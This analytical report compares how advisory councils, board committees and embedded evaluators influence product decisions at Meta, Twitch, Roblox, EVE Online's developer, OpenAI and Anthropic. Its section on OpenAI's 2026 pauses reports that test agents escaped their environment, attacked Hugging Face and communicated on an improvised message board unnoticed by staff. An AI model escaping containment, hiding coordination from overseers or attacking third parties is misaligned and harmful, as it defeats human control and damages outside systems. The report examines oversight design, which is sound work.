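Meta agreed on 26 August 2026 to settle the states' lawsuit and accept an age limit on cosmetic procedure filters. The company had been on trial in Oakland for a week, and Zuckerberg was expected to testify, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The proposed terms ban the filters for users under 18 and require Meta to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The settlement needed court approval and is not a finding that the filters cause harm.

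The settlement also gives Meta an independent auditor with wide access to information, who can take concerns to the attorneys general. None of the experts Meta consulted in 2019 and 2020 had that right. If Meta quietly allowed the filters again, the auditor could tell officials who can take the company back to court.

Zuckerberg's 2020 decision rates 2 because Meta allowed the filters but did not recommend them. The evidence is Zuckerberg's own testimony, in which he said outside feedback led to the temporary ban and described the final policy as a balance. The ban would have rated 3 if it had lasted. The experts got very little on their main concern, teenagers' access to the filters.

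The 2026 ban restricts the feature to adults, a change of size 3, but the states deserve most of the credit. They had the legal power to bring Meta to trial, and the filters were a small part of a case about how Meta designed its platforms for young people. The experts' advice did help the states argue that Meta had known about the risks. According to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), the states relied heavily on internal research and communications that Meta had to hand over before the trial.

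Advice that Zuckerberg could reject in April 2020 without immediate consequences later became evidence against Meta. OpenAI faced a similar risk over adult mode. A company that has watched Meta's trials may take a unanimous warning more seriously. It may also ask its lawyers whether to seek advice at all, or tell its experts to give their opinions by phone rather than in writing.

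## How much say do advisory councils have at game companies?

Players of EVE Online, a space game, elect a council that has won several changes from the game's developer, most of them small. Twitch and Roblox choose their own safety advisers, and there is little public evidence that these advisers have changed any particular decision. EVE's council has an advantage because it represents paying customers, who can leave. But customers can leave without a council's help, and in 2011 the developer changed course only after many of them had left.

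### Advisers the company picks

Twitch, Amazon's site where people broadcast themselves playing games, set up its Safety Advisory Council in May 2020. The nine members included streamers, moderators, the cyberbullying researcher Sameer Hinduja, and T.L. Taylor, who co-founded a group that promotes diversity in gaming. They advised on draft policies and new safety features. According to NBC New York's *Twitch terminates all members of its Safety Advisory Council* (2024), their topics included nudity, banned users, children on Twitch, and "hate raids", in which crowds of accounts flood a streamer's chat with abuse.

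Twitch paid council members between $10,000 and $20,000 a year, about as much as Axon paid members of its ethics board. On 6 May 2024 it emailed them to say that their contracts would all end on 31 May and that it would not make that year's second payment. Twitch may have been trying to save money, since it had a year earlier laid off about 50 employees who monitored harmful behaviour, but the nine advisers cost at most $180,000 a year.

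Twitch said the council would in future consist mainly of Twitch Ambassadors, streamers whom the company selects for their contribution to the community. It had more than 180 Ambassadors and expected to hear "even more voices and perspectives". Streamers know about hate raids from experience, but one who needs Twitch to reach an audience may be slower to criticise the company than a professor with a university salary.

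Twitch's council rates 1 (consulted only) for size of change, based on Twitch's description of its work and on press reporting. Members discussed the rules on nudity, but neither source includes an example of a rule that changed because of them. Twitch could also end the council with an email, as Twitter did with its own.

Roblox, a platform where many children play games made by other users, consults a Teen Council and a Global Parent Council. It made two large safety changes while it had these advisers. In November 2025, Roblox (2025) announced that users would have to pass an age check before chatting. In June 2026 it began introducing separate accounts for different ages, and Webwise, an Irish internet safety service, says chat is off by default for children aged 5 to 8.

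When Roblox (2026) described the new accounts to parents, it quoted Denny Handlin, an Australian father on the Parent Council, who called them "a big win for parents". Handlin said the council had been discussing where parents could have more direct control. Roblox may well have added some controls because of that discussion, but it has not said which ones or what it had planned before. This case rates 1, as does OpenAI's similar use of a favourable quotation from a council member when it launched trusted contact.

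Roblox's Teen Council helped write safety advice for other teenagers, according to the company's *Tips for Youth*. Teenagers are probably good at this, but helping to write a guide to safe chatting doesn't give them a say in Roblox's decisions about who can use chat.

Roblox also had to satisfy governments. In a response to Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, Roblox explained how it corrects mistaken age checks and looks for children who use somebody else's account. Ofcom is a more likely source of pressure for the age checks than either council, because it can demand answers about whether the checks work, while a parent on a council can tell the company, for example, that a settings page is confusing.

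There appears to be no publicly documented case of an independent advisory board changing a product decision at a company that runs gambling games. Such a case would make a useful comparison, because the customers who spend the most on these games may also be the ones the games harm most.

### Advisers the players elect

EVE Online is a game in which thousands of players share one universe, form alliances and fight over territory. Its Icelandic developer, CCP (renamed Fenris Creations in 2026), created the Council of Stellar Management after players suspected CCP staff of corruption. Players elect ten members for a term of about a year, and the company picks two more from the candidates who finished 11th to 20th.

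Members sign a confidentiality agreement, meet developers online throughout the year and can attend a five-day summit in Iceland. According to CCP's *The Council of Stellar Management*, they see long-term plans, early ideas that the company may never build, and features in active development. They usually see a feature's final details only shortly before the public does, when there may be time to correct a number but little time to rethink the feature.

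CCP pays for council members' travel to the summit and gives them free subscriptions on up to five accounts. Members can criticise the company in public, but they need its agreement to reveal what it told them in private. CCP can dismiss a member who breaks the rules, but doing so may upset the players who elected that member.

The council and CCP publish minutes of their summits, which OpenAI has not promised to do for its well-being council. The minutes are incomplete because CCP has held back some details for "operational or marketing reasons", according to EVE News 24's *CSM Winter Summit Minutes & changes to the election process* (2018). Imperium News reported that by the council's fourteenth term, CCP was also replacing transcripts with shorter summaries, which makes it harder to see who asked for what.

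The electorate is not a fair sample of players either. Each subscribed account gets one vote, so someone with five accounts has five votes. Turnout is low. The record, 59,109 votes in 2012, was 16.63% of those available, according to CCP's *CSM 7*. In the November 2026 election, players cast 32,675 votes. *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives* (2026), by the blogger wilhelm2451, a member of the Goonswarm alliance, reports that Goonswarm persuaded players to submit the same ballot from 6,470 accounts, about 20% of the votes. The alliance won three of the ten elected seats.

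Organised voting makes the council less representative but probably more powerful. If an alliance can get 6,470 accounts to vote the same way, CCP has to consider how many of them the alliance could persuade to stop paying.

### The summer of 2011

The best-known test of the council began with a plan to sell virtual goods for real money. In November 2010 CCP's senior producer, Arnar Hrafn Gylfason, assured players that the company had "already polished" its strategy with the council's help. Players no longer believed this by the following June, when the blogger nosygamer (2011) quoted it.

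The council was worried about the next expansion, Incarna, well before its release. The anthropologist Ireland (2013) interviewed players, council members and developers for *"Democracy" in a Virtual World* and found that the council raised serious concerns at its winter summit. CCP did not address them, and the members published an open letter about the worsening relationship. CCP had spent five years developing Incarna and went ahead with it. These early warnings rate 1.

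Incarna gave players human characters for the first time, with a room to walk around in. A new shop sold clothes for them, including a monocle that cost about $68. Then somebody leaked an internal newsletter headed "Greed is Good?", which discussed selling items that could help players win fights. This was a much bigger threat than an expensive monocle to people who had spent years building up their ships and alliances. They protested in the game on what PC Gamer's *How greedy microtransactions sparked EVE Online's disastrous Summer of Rage* calls "an unprecedented scale".

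CCP flew the newly elected council to Reykjavik for an emergency meeting on 30 June and 1 July. CCP and the council published statements the next day, which CCP Navigator (2011) posted together in *Accord reached at CCP's special summit*.

| What the council raised | What CCP promised |
|---|---|
| The shop might sell advantages in combat | To sell only vanity items in the shop, and to discuss any borderline proposal with the council "at the earliest possible stage" |
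| Players could no longer rotate their docked ships on screen ("ship spinning") | To bring the feature back in some form, and to let players switch off the new rooms until then |
| The minimum recommended computer could run only one copy of Incarna at a time | To work on a minimum specification for running several |
| CCP had explained its prices badly and launched with too few cheap items | To explain the prices and add more cheap items |

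The return of ship spinning is the clearest success. CCP wrote that the members "vehemently demanded" it and had helped the company understand why players cared about the feature. The change was of size 2 (details changed), and CCP itself linked it to the members' advice. OpenAI has published nothing as specific about its well-being council.

CCP's promise not to sell combat advantages in the shop is weaker evidence of the council's influence because CCP said it had never planned to sell them. The company also did not permanently rule out such sales. When asked to do so, Gylfason replied that "never" put him "in an awkward position", according to Engadget's *EVE Online press conference answers vital questions* (2011).

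#### The minutes and the cancellations

The full minutes of the emergency meeting did not appear until 9 September. Under CCP's rules, neither side could publish them without the other's approval. In *CSM Special Summit*, CCP Xhagen (2011), the employee who managed the project, attributed the delay to strong opinions on both sides about content and tone. One of Ireland's informants said more bluntly that CCP's staff had tried to add marketing language and the members had refused to sign.

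The approval rule gave the council a small veto over the minutes. CCP badly wanted the council's endorsement, and each week without minutes gave the gaming press more to report. Members couldn't reveal what CCP had shown them, but they could tell reporters they were unhappy. The same rule would have let CCP hold back minutes it disliked, so it helped the council mainly because CCP was the side that needed good publicity.

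When the minutes came out, many players concluded that CCP had ignored the council. According to Ireland, the company lost roughly 8% of its accounts within about three weeks. PC Invasion reported that the chief executive, Hilmar Pétursson, then apologised and admitted that "red flags raised by very smart people" inside CCP and in the community had gone unheeded. CCP cut its worldwide staff by 20% and returned to working on spaceships. Ireland writes that its November expansion met the council's demands.

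The 2012 election figures give a rough idea of what the cancellations cost. If 59,109 votes were 16.63% of eligible accounts, there were about 355,000 accounts in all. An 8% loss from a similar total would be about 28,000 accounts. If each paid $15 a month, CCP would have had to replace

$$28{,}000 \times \$15 = \$420{,}000$$

a month, or the price of more than 6,000 monocles.

#### Did the council or the customers change CCP's mind?

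The council raised similar objections before and after the protests. CCP heard them in the winter and released Incarna anyway. It gave in by the autumn, when it also faced angry players, bad press and falling revenue. This suggests that the advice had little effect on CCP's overall direction until customers' anger was costing the company money. Several of Ireland's informants thought so too, and one said that CCP "only pays attention to the media".

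But the council helped create that pressure. Its members led large alliances and had contacts in the press, and Ireland argues that they were more willing than earlier councils to use publicity to put financial pressure on CCP. Without them, the protests might have faded after the company's first apology. Most of the cancellations would probably have happened anyway, because the leaked newsletter and the monocle would still have angered players.

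CCP's retreat from Incarna's direction rates 3 (launch delayed or restricted) because CCP deprioritized work it had planned. The evidence that the council played a part is the timing and the reports of participants, who disagree.

### Promises to consult, from 2019 to 2026

CCP did not always keep its promise to discuss borderline sales with the council early. In late 2019 it began selling a pack that included a million skill points, which characters normally build up slowly. CCP had designed the pack for beginners, but anyone could buy it, and players were furious. Within a day, CCP admitted in *Skillpoints, Cash & New Players* that it "should have spoken with the CSM" first, and it decided to offer the pack only to new players. The restriction is a change of size 3, but CCP attributed it to players' anger, and the council's influence rates 0 because CCP had not consulted it.

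CCP had a serious reason to sell such packs. In early 2019, only 4.09% of new players were still playing after 30 days, and many beginners felt they could never catch up with veterans. People who quit after a week would not vote in a council election, so CCP could fairly suspect that its elected advisers undervalued these players.

In early 2022, current and former council members wrote an open letter against another product, the Prospector Pack, which gave beginners a fully equipped mining ship and the skills to fly it. CCP replied directly to the letter, removed the pack from its own web store until players could supply the ships themselves, and promised the council a quarterly meeting about such sales. This case rates 3. The evidence is fairly good, though MMOBomb's *CCP Pulls Prospector Pack After Complaints From Players* credits players in general for the withdrawal, which came nine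 days after the launch. The pack also has an undated listing on the Epic Games Store, so CCP may have kept selling it elsewhere.

By 2025 the council was helping to decide what went into the packs. In *Mastering New Value packs* (2025), CCP credited feedback from the council and other players for its decision to remove items that veterans didn't need, a documented change of size 2. The council's advice had made the packs better value, but the new packs for veterans contained up to 1.75 million skill points and cost up to $200. CCP had apologised in 2019 for letting veterans buy a million, which players had objected to.

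The council, or at least its largest voting bloc, seems to have had less success in a 2026 dispute over how quickly big alliances can move their fleets. EVE Online's *The Future of Force Projection with FC Okami* (2026) says the company heard about this issue more than any other through the council and other channels. Large alliances could reach distant fights so fast that small groups struggled to gain a foothold. The company weakened the jump gates that make this possible, a change wilhelm2451 calls a waste of developers' time.

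Seven of the twelve members at the time came from the regions those alliances dominate, so they had an obvious reason to object. Their private arguments are not public, and the case rates 1. Wilhelm2451 sees a long history of CCP ignoring such members. Players in a small alliance might reply that CCP was right not to let the biggest voting bloc protect its advantage.

### What voters can and can't add

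Advisers elected by customers have leverage over a company that doesn't depend on their contracts, because their voters can hurt the company. Twitch's users had no obvious reason to leave when it dismissed nine advisers they had never chosen. If CCP dismissed the three members from Goonswarm, it would risk offending the players behind 6,470 accounts, who had just shown they could act together. Elected members can also tell a company roughly how many customers will object to a plan, which a psychologist on an appointed council usually can't.

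This leverage works only when customers dislike the product. If ChatGPT's subscribers had elected the well-being council, many might have voted for candidates who wanted adult mode, and the council might never have issued its unanimous warning in January 2026. People who become dependent on a chatbot may be its most loyal customers. Children who get past an age check would not have a vote, nor would relatives who see the harm but don't use the product.

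Elected members can also lack expertise in the game itself. Ireland writes that, before 2011, CCP considered changing how fleets travel through EVE's lawless regions when few council members had lived there. The large alliances then organised to win seats, partly to supply that experience. Players also often misjudge how long changes take to build. The council's chairman in 2011 spoke of an "enormous gulf of understanding" between players and developers, and told Gamereactor that some players treated members who acknowledged such practical limits as having sold out to CCP.

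Appointed experts can gain some of the same leverage by showing that many people agree with them. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI held no election, but they collected more than 600 replies from their field before making recommendations. OpenAI adopted some of the advice and declined the main request. Mathematicians could embarrass the company, but cancelling all their subscriptions would hardly have affected its revenue.

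## Do board committees and embedded evaluators have more power than advisers?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors, can halt the release of a model, which the company's advisory councils can't do. Its chair testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays twice. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company, examine its models and records. They can see and publish more than OpenAI has promised its well-being council, but they can't stop a release.

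### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The committee began in 2024 by making recommendations to OpenAI's board. It spent 90 days reviewing the company's safety procedures, and in September 2024 the board made it an oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the new arrangement, company leaders brief the members on safety evaluations before major releases. The committee and the full board can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

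The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by advocates who criticised the restructuring. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the company's directors. It can require the company to reduce a risk, even if that means halting a release. When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests.

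That last rule could matter more than the veto. An adviser who opposes a profitable product normally has to persuade executives that the harm outweighs the money, but under this rule the money should not count. Much depends on what "safety and security" covers, though, and OpenAI hasn't published its interpretation or the contract that gives the committee its right of approval. The phrase presumably covers a model that can break into computer systems, but it is much less clear that the committee could have vetoed adult mode because of the risk of emotional dependence.

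In routine cases the committee supervises other people's decisions. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and the committee oversees those choices. Its members therefore rely heavily on managers to tell them what is going wrong.

They may also lack the time to find out for themselves. All of them are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them. Nearly all the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people overseeing OpenAI also run it. Kolter was the exception, and the agreements with the attorneys general required at least one more director who wasn't on the company's board by late October 2026.

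Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the committee in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) mentions only the nonprofit's board, so this appointment may have met the requirement. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and did not think that OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make it acceptable. He could have raised these concerns on an advisory council, but on the committee he can also vote to hold back a model.

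#### Has the committee ever delayed a release?

Kolter answered this question in May 2026, while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, he said, the committee had delayed models by asking for more information before its final review. He also said nobody had pushed back.

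The two requests rate 3 for size of change (launch delayed or restricted). The evidence is sworn testimony from the chair, which is stronger than most public evidence about advisory councils. But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Kolter's description would fit either a two-day delay to finish a test or a two-month delay to fix a dangerous model. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and these delays don't yet meet that standard.

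The lack of resistance may mean that OpenAI's managers fully accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that caused them little trouble. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

#### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in the following months. In July it disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. On 18 August OpenAI said it would slow its training and adopt new safeguards, because of the attack and because its Astra model might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. The second pause was longer, from 20 September to 1 October, and came after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's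 *Managing frontier AI risk*.

There appears to be no public evidence that the committee ordered either pause. OpenAI has said that the committee oversees its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but that role began after the damage. It is also unclear whether members knew about the earlier warning signs. In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board but failed to see why it mattered. In late June, staff responding to suspicious activity traced it to a test of the model and advised that the test did not need to be stopped. The committee had the power to overrule them, but could have used it only if someone had told members about that advice.

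In late September OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Christiano had joined the committee about two weeks earlier, but he may not have influenced the decision. It came during the second pause and after a summer of embarrassing incidents, so OpenAI had plenty of other reasons to hold the model back.

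The committee's influence on the pauses and on GPT-6.1 Astra therefore rates 0 on present evidence. This finding is weak because the public learned of the two earlier delays only when Kolter testified in a lawsuit. If the committee had demanded the September pause, the public might well not know.

### Anthropic's trust elects directors

Anthropic gave outsiders power over its board rather than its releases. In 2023, the company described its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They elect some of its directors, and the company planned for them to eventually elect a majority. Anthropic must notify the trustees before certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Under its October 2024 safety policy, managers also had to tell the trustees about important risk decisions before going ahead.

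None of this amounts to a veto over a launch. Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model on Friday and the trustees learn on Wednesday that it may be dangerous. They can tell the directors what they think, but only as advisers. They could replace the directors they elected, and the new directors could overrule or dismiss the chief executive, but by then the model would probably have been public for weeks.

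Over several years, the power to choose directors could matter more than a veto. A chief executive who answers to directors the trust chose has reason to avoid launches the trustees would hate, and may never propose them.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless because a large enough majority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent, and Anthropic had not said how large that majority had to be. The company had described this provision as a failsafe in case an untested arrangement went wrong. Its general counsel told *Time* that year that Amazon and Google, two of its largest investors, held no voting shares, so their stakes would not count towards such a majority. That is a good answer to the fear that those two companies could take control, but it does not address the other stockholders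 or the size of the majority.

There appears to be no public case in which the trust changed a release, so it rates 0. The trust was designed to elect directors, not to block individual releases, so this rating doesn't mean it has failed. But anyone who wants outsiders to stop a particular product can't rely on it.

### What embedded evaluators may see and publish

Outside testers had worked with OpenAI for years before any of them were embedded in the company. As of November 2025, their contracts treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and required written approval before testers published anything, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI said it reviewed their drafts for confidentiality and accuracy. It offered to pay all of them, though some declined, and payment never depended on the results.

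Even under those terms, testers sometimes got an unusually clear response. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review how it had estimated the worst possible misuse. It changed its procedure because of their comments, published a list of the recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others. OpenAI's well-being council has received no public answer like this. The assessors' advice changed how OpenAI measured the risk, but there is no sign that it changed the release, so its influence on the deployment decision rates 1 (consulted only).

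Testing a nearly finished model comes too late to prevent harm during development. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents escaped at that stage, long before a release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is one of the organisations that would do the work, but the timing of the attack supports it.

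In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out some of the terms. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes other terms.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
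| Staff | Six people | Staff whom OpenAI has screened and approved |
| Question | Do models try to undermine their developers' control, and would OpenAI notice? | How well do OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception? |
| Access | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers in the first stage | A handful of models, at least one of them for internal use only, and selected tests and records |
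| Publication | Two reports | One report, without results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

METR's first assessment covers misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within the access OpenAI has agreed to. Goodfire, by contrast, works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. It will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

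Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond its computing costs, though OpenAI also provides equipment and office space. Its staff can ask for more access as they work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go straight to the committee.

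Under its agreement, Apollo can't publish what an employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, but OpenAI declines to confirm this and the records don't show it, Apollo has to leave it out. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its findings.

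This protects OpenAI from rumours, since an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. It also gives OpenAI some control over the most awkward discoveries. Readers would learn that something was missing but not what it was, and most would struggle to tell a trivial omission from a serious one.

The evaluators nevertheless have a stronger right to publish than testers had a year earlier, when OpenAI had to approve their publications. Apollo and Transluce can now at least tell the public when redactions have weakened a report. The change matters for other companies too, because AI developers have commonly kept control of what outsiders disclose. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, but each decided which of its non-public information METR could reveal.

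Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI has also asked assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is sensible for a security flaw, because an early report would help attackers. But delaying a warning about a coming release could mean that the public hears about the problem only after the model is out.

### Altman's pledge of "employee-like access"

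The agreements disappointed many researchers because Altman had promised more. Anthropic had pledged to give embedded evaluators the access its employees have, and on 12 September Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the evaluators' access was very narrow. According to Von Arx, only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

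Von Arx argued that employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing". For example, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's staff knew about the message board that agents had built in May. An evaluator who had only the records OpenAI chose to hand over might not have known to ask for the relevant ones, but a puzzled comment on Slack could have prompted an investigation.

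Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been the technical contact for two outside organisations that investigated the attack. He called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

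OpenAI's critics should take its reasons for caution seriously. Someone with an employee's access could leak valuable secrets, perhaps by accident, and a company that has just had a major security failure might well restrict who can reach its systems. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of the pledge, but he also points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to let these organisations in. Transluce expects a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027. If that happens, the pilot will look like a cautious start. But Altman did not describe the pledge as a goal to work towards over several years, and access granted next spring would come too late for evaluators to assess this winter's training.

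#### Apollo's complaint

The first public dispute came less than three weeks after the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Apollo had planned to look at training, testing and internal use. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent it from reaching a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

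The two sides may have understood the agreement differently. OpenAI had listed the access it would provide for the first of Apollo's two stages, and may regard the second as still open. Without the full contract, outsiders can't judge who is right.

Apollo's right to describe its working conditions let Meinke object publicly, under his own name, while the assessment was still going on and OpenAI still had time to widen it. By contrast, the well-being council's objection to adult mode became public only through a leak.

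### Deciding, seeing and publishing

Board committees, embedded evaluators and advisers hold different combinations of three powers: deciding what happens to a release, seeing what the company knows, and publishing what they find.

| Body | Decide | See | Publish | Size of change so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | Can halt releases | Briefings from company leaders and Transluce's unredacted report | Little known beyond the chair's testimony | 3, from two delays |
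| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects directors but can't veto launches | Notice of major corporate changes and, under the 2024 policy, risk decisions | Not part of the role Anthropic described | 0 |
| Apollo and Transluce | No | Selected models and records | Yes, after redactions | 0, as the pilots have only begun |
| OpenAI's well-being council | No | Whatever OpenAI shows it | No announced right | 3 for adult mode, from timing alone |
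| Mathematicians' advisory group | No | Its access is confidential | Yes, on its own website | 2 |

The power to decide has little effect when the people who hold it don't know what is happening. Suppose ten of a company's planned launches each contain a serious hidden danger, and the company would go ahead with all ten if no one intervened. A committee that can halt any launch but hears about only two of the dangers will stop two launches. Evaluators with no formal authority who find eight of the dangers will stop four launches if the company heeds half their warnings. If the evaluators report to the committee and it acts on everything they find, together they will stop eight.

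OpenAI has made a small start on this combination. Transluce will give the Safety and Security Committee its full findings, including anything OpenAI removes from the public report. This gives part-time directors information that OpenAI's managers don't write, which directors badly need if they have no staff of their own. But Transluce is studying how well OpenAI tests its models for problems such as deception. No embedded evaluator has the job of studying whether a companion feature makes lonely people lonelier.

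Evaluators can put pressure on a company by publishing their findings, even when they have no say over its releases. A METR report in November on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it rarely creates public pressure because the public doesn't hear its objections.

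Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to holding all three powers, but it can overrule the company only on individual posts. A company would give up much more by creating a body with the same powers over whole products, since that body could cancel a launch after a year of work and publicly explain why.

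## Which design choices give advisers leverage over a risky launch?

Advisers have most clearly delayed or stopped a launch when they could take their case to someone with the power to stop it. Seeing the company's own data early also seems to help. The right to publish has so far been associated with smaller changes.

The table compares the main bodies by seven design features:

- Early: the company consulted them before it had publicly committed itself.
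- Data: they saw test results or similar internal records.
- Limits: both sides agreed in advance which results would stop the launch.
- Reply: the company had to answer their advice.
- Publish: they could make their advice public.
- Route: they could reach someone able to stop the launch.
- Secure: the company could not easily remove them or cut off their money.

"No" includes features a company has never announced, and a question mark means the public evidence is inconclusive. In the last column, "company" means the decision-maker documented the link between the advice and the change.

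| Body and decision | Early | Data | Limits | Reply | Publish | Route | Secure | Size of change | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council, adult mode | No | ? | No | No | No | ? | ? | 3 | Timing |
| Mathematicians' group, October release | Partly | ? | No | No | Yes | ? | Yes | 2 | Company |
| DeepMind Health's reviewers, Streams app | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | ? | No | 2 | Participants |
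| Google's council, cancelled before it met | Planned | ? | No | No | ? | ? | No | 0 | None |
| Axon's board, face recognition | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Yes | ? | 3 | Company |
| Axon's board, school drones | No | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | ? | 3 | Timing |
| Drug-trial committee, torcetrapib | Partly | Yes | Usual | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | 4 | Company |
| Meta's Oversight Board, AI labels | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | ? | Partly | 2 | Company |
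| Experts on Instagram filters | Partly | ? | No | No | ? | No | No | 2 | Company |
| EVE Online's council, Incarna | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | ? | Partly | 3 | Participants and timing |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, two delays | ? | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | ? | 3 | Participants |
| Anthropic's trust | ? | ? | No | No | No | Yes | No | 0 | None |
| Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | 0 | None |

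Three cases combine a large change with good evidence: torcetrapib, Axon's decision on face recognition and the two delays at OpenAI. In all three, the advisers or directors could reach someone who could say no, but none could publish freely. The three bodies that could publish freely each changed only details. These are a few cases that happened to become public, and the bodies were asking for different things, so the table can only suggest which features matter, not measure their separate effects.

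### Early notice, data and limits

Axon's decision on face recognition best supports early consultation, because the company had no launch to cancel when its board advised against the technology. The best counterexample is torcetrapib, a drug that Pfizer abandoned on the advice of the trial's safety committee two days after its chief executive had praised it in public. The committee could point to deaths in the trial, and evidence that strong can make up for late advice. Advisers on a chatbot will seldom have such evidence, so they have more need of the time that early consultation gives them.

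A company can also forget or avoid its advisers unless something obliges it to consult them. Meta has had a Safety Advisory Council since 2009. After Meta ended fact-checking, the council wrote to complain that Meta had not consulted it about the "sweeping changes", according to MediaPost's *Safety Council To Meta*.

The torcetrapib trial is also the best example of why access to data matters, since the committee knew about the deaths before Pfizer did. DeepMind Health's reviewers, however, had almost unfettered access and changed only details of an app. Advisers would still struggle without access. Even the Oversight Board, with its staff and large budget, says in *Working in Partnership* that it depends on information "that only Meta can provide". Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold information, send it late or bury the important part in a long document. They suggest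 that advisers check management's reports against those of internal auditors, outside assessors and employees they trust.

The main support for setting limits in advance comes from drug trials. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares such limits to the rule that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far. The exchange writes the rule beforehand so that nobody has to invent one in a panic. Such conditions can lose their force when the people who set them leave. Axon's board said in 2019 what would make it reconsider face recognition, but most of the people who had set those conditions were gone by the time Axon tested the technology in 2025.

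### A reply and a public record

Meta's duty to respond has led to changes that outsiders can trace, such as its broader labels for AI content. Despite that duty, Meta has kept some recommendations "under assessment" for more than two years. It is unclear how often Meta follows the advice. The home page of the Oversight Board (2024) lists 60% of recommendations as "implemented or in progress", while board members say elsewhere that Meta has adopted about 75% at least in part. The home page counts fewer recommendations and may be out of date.

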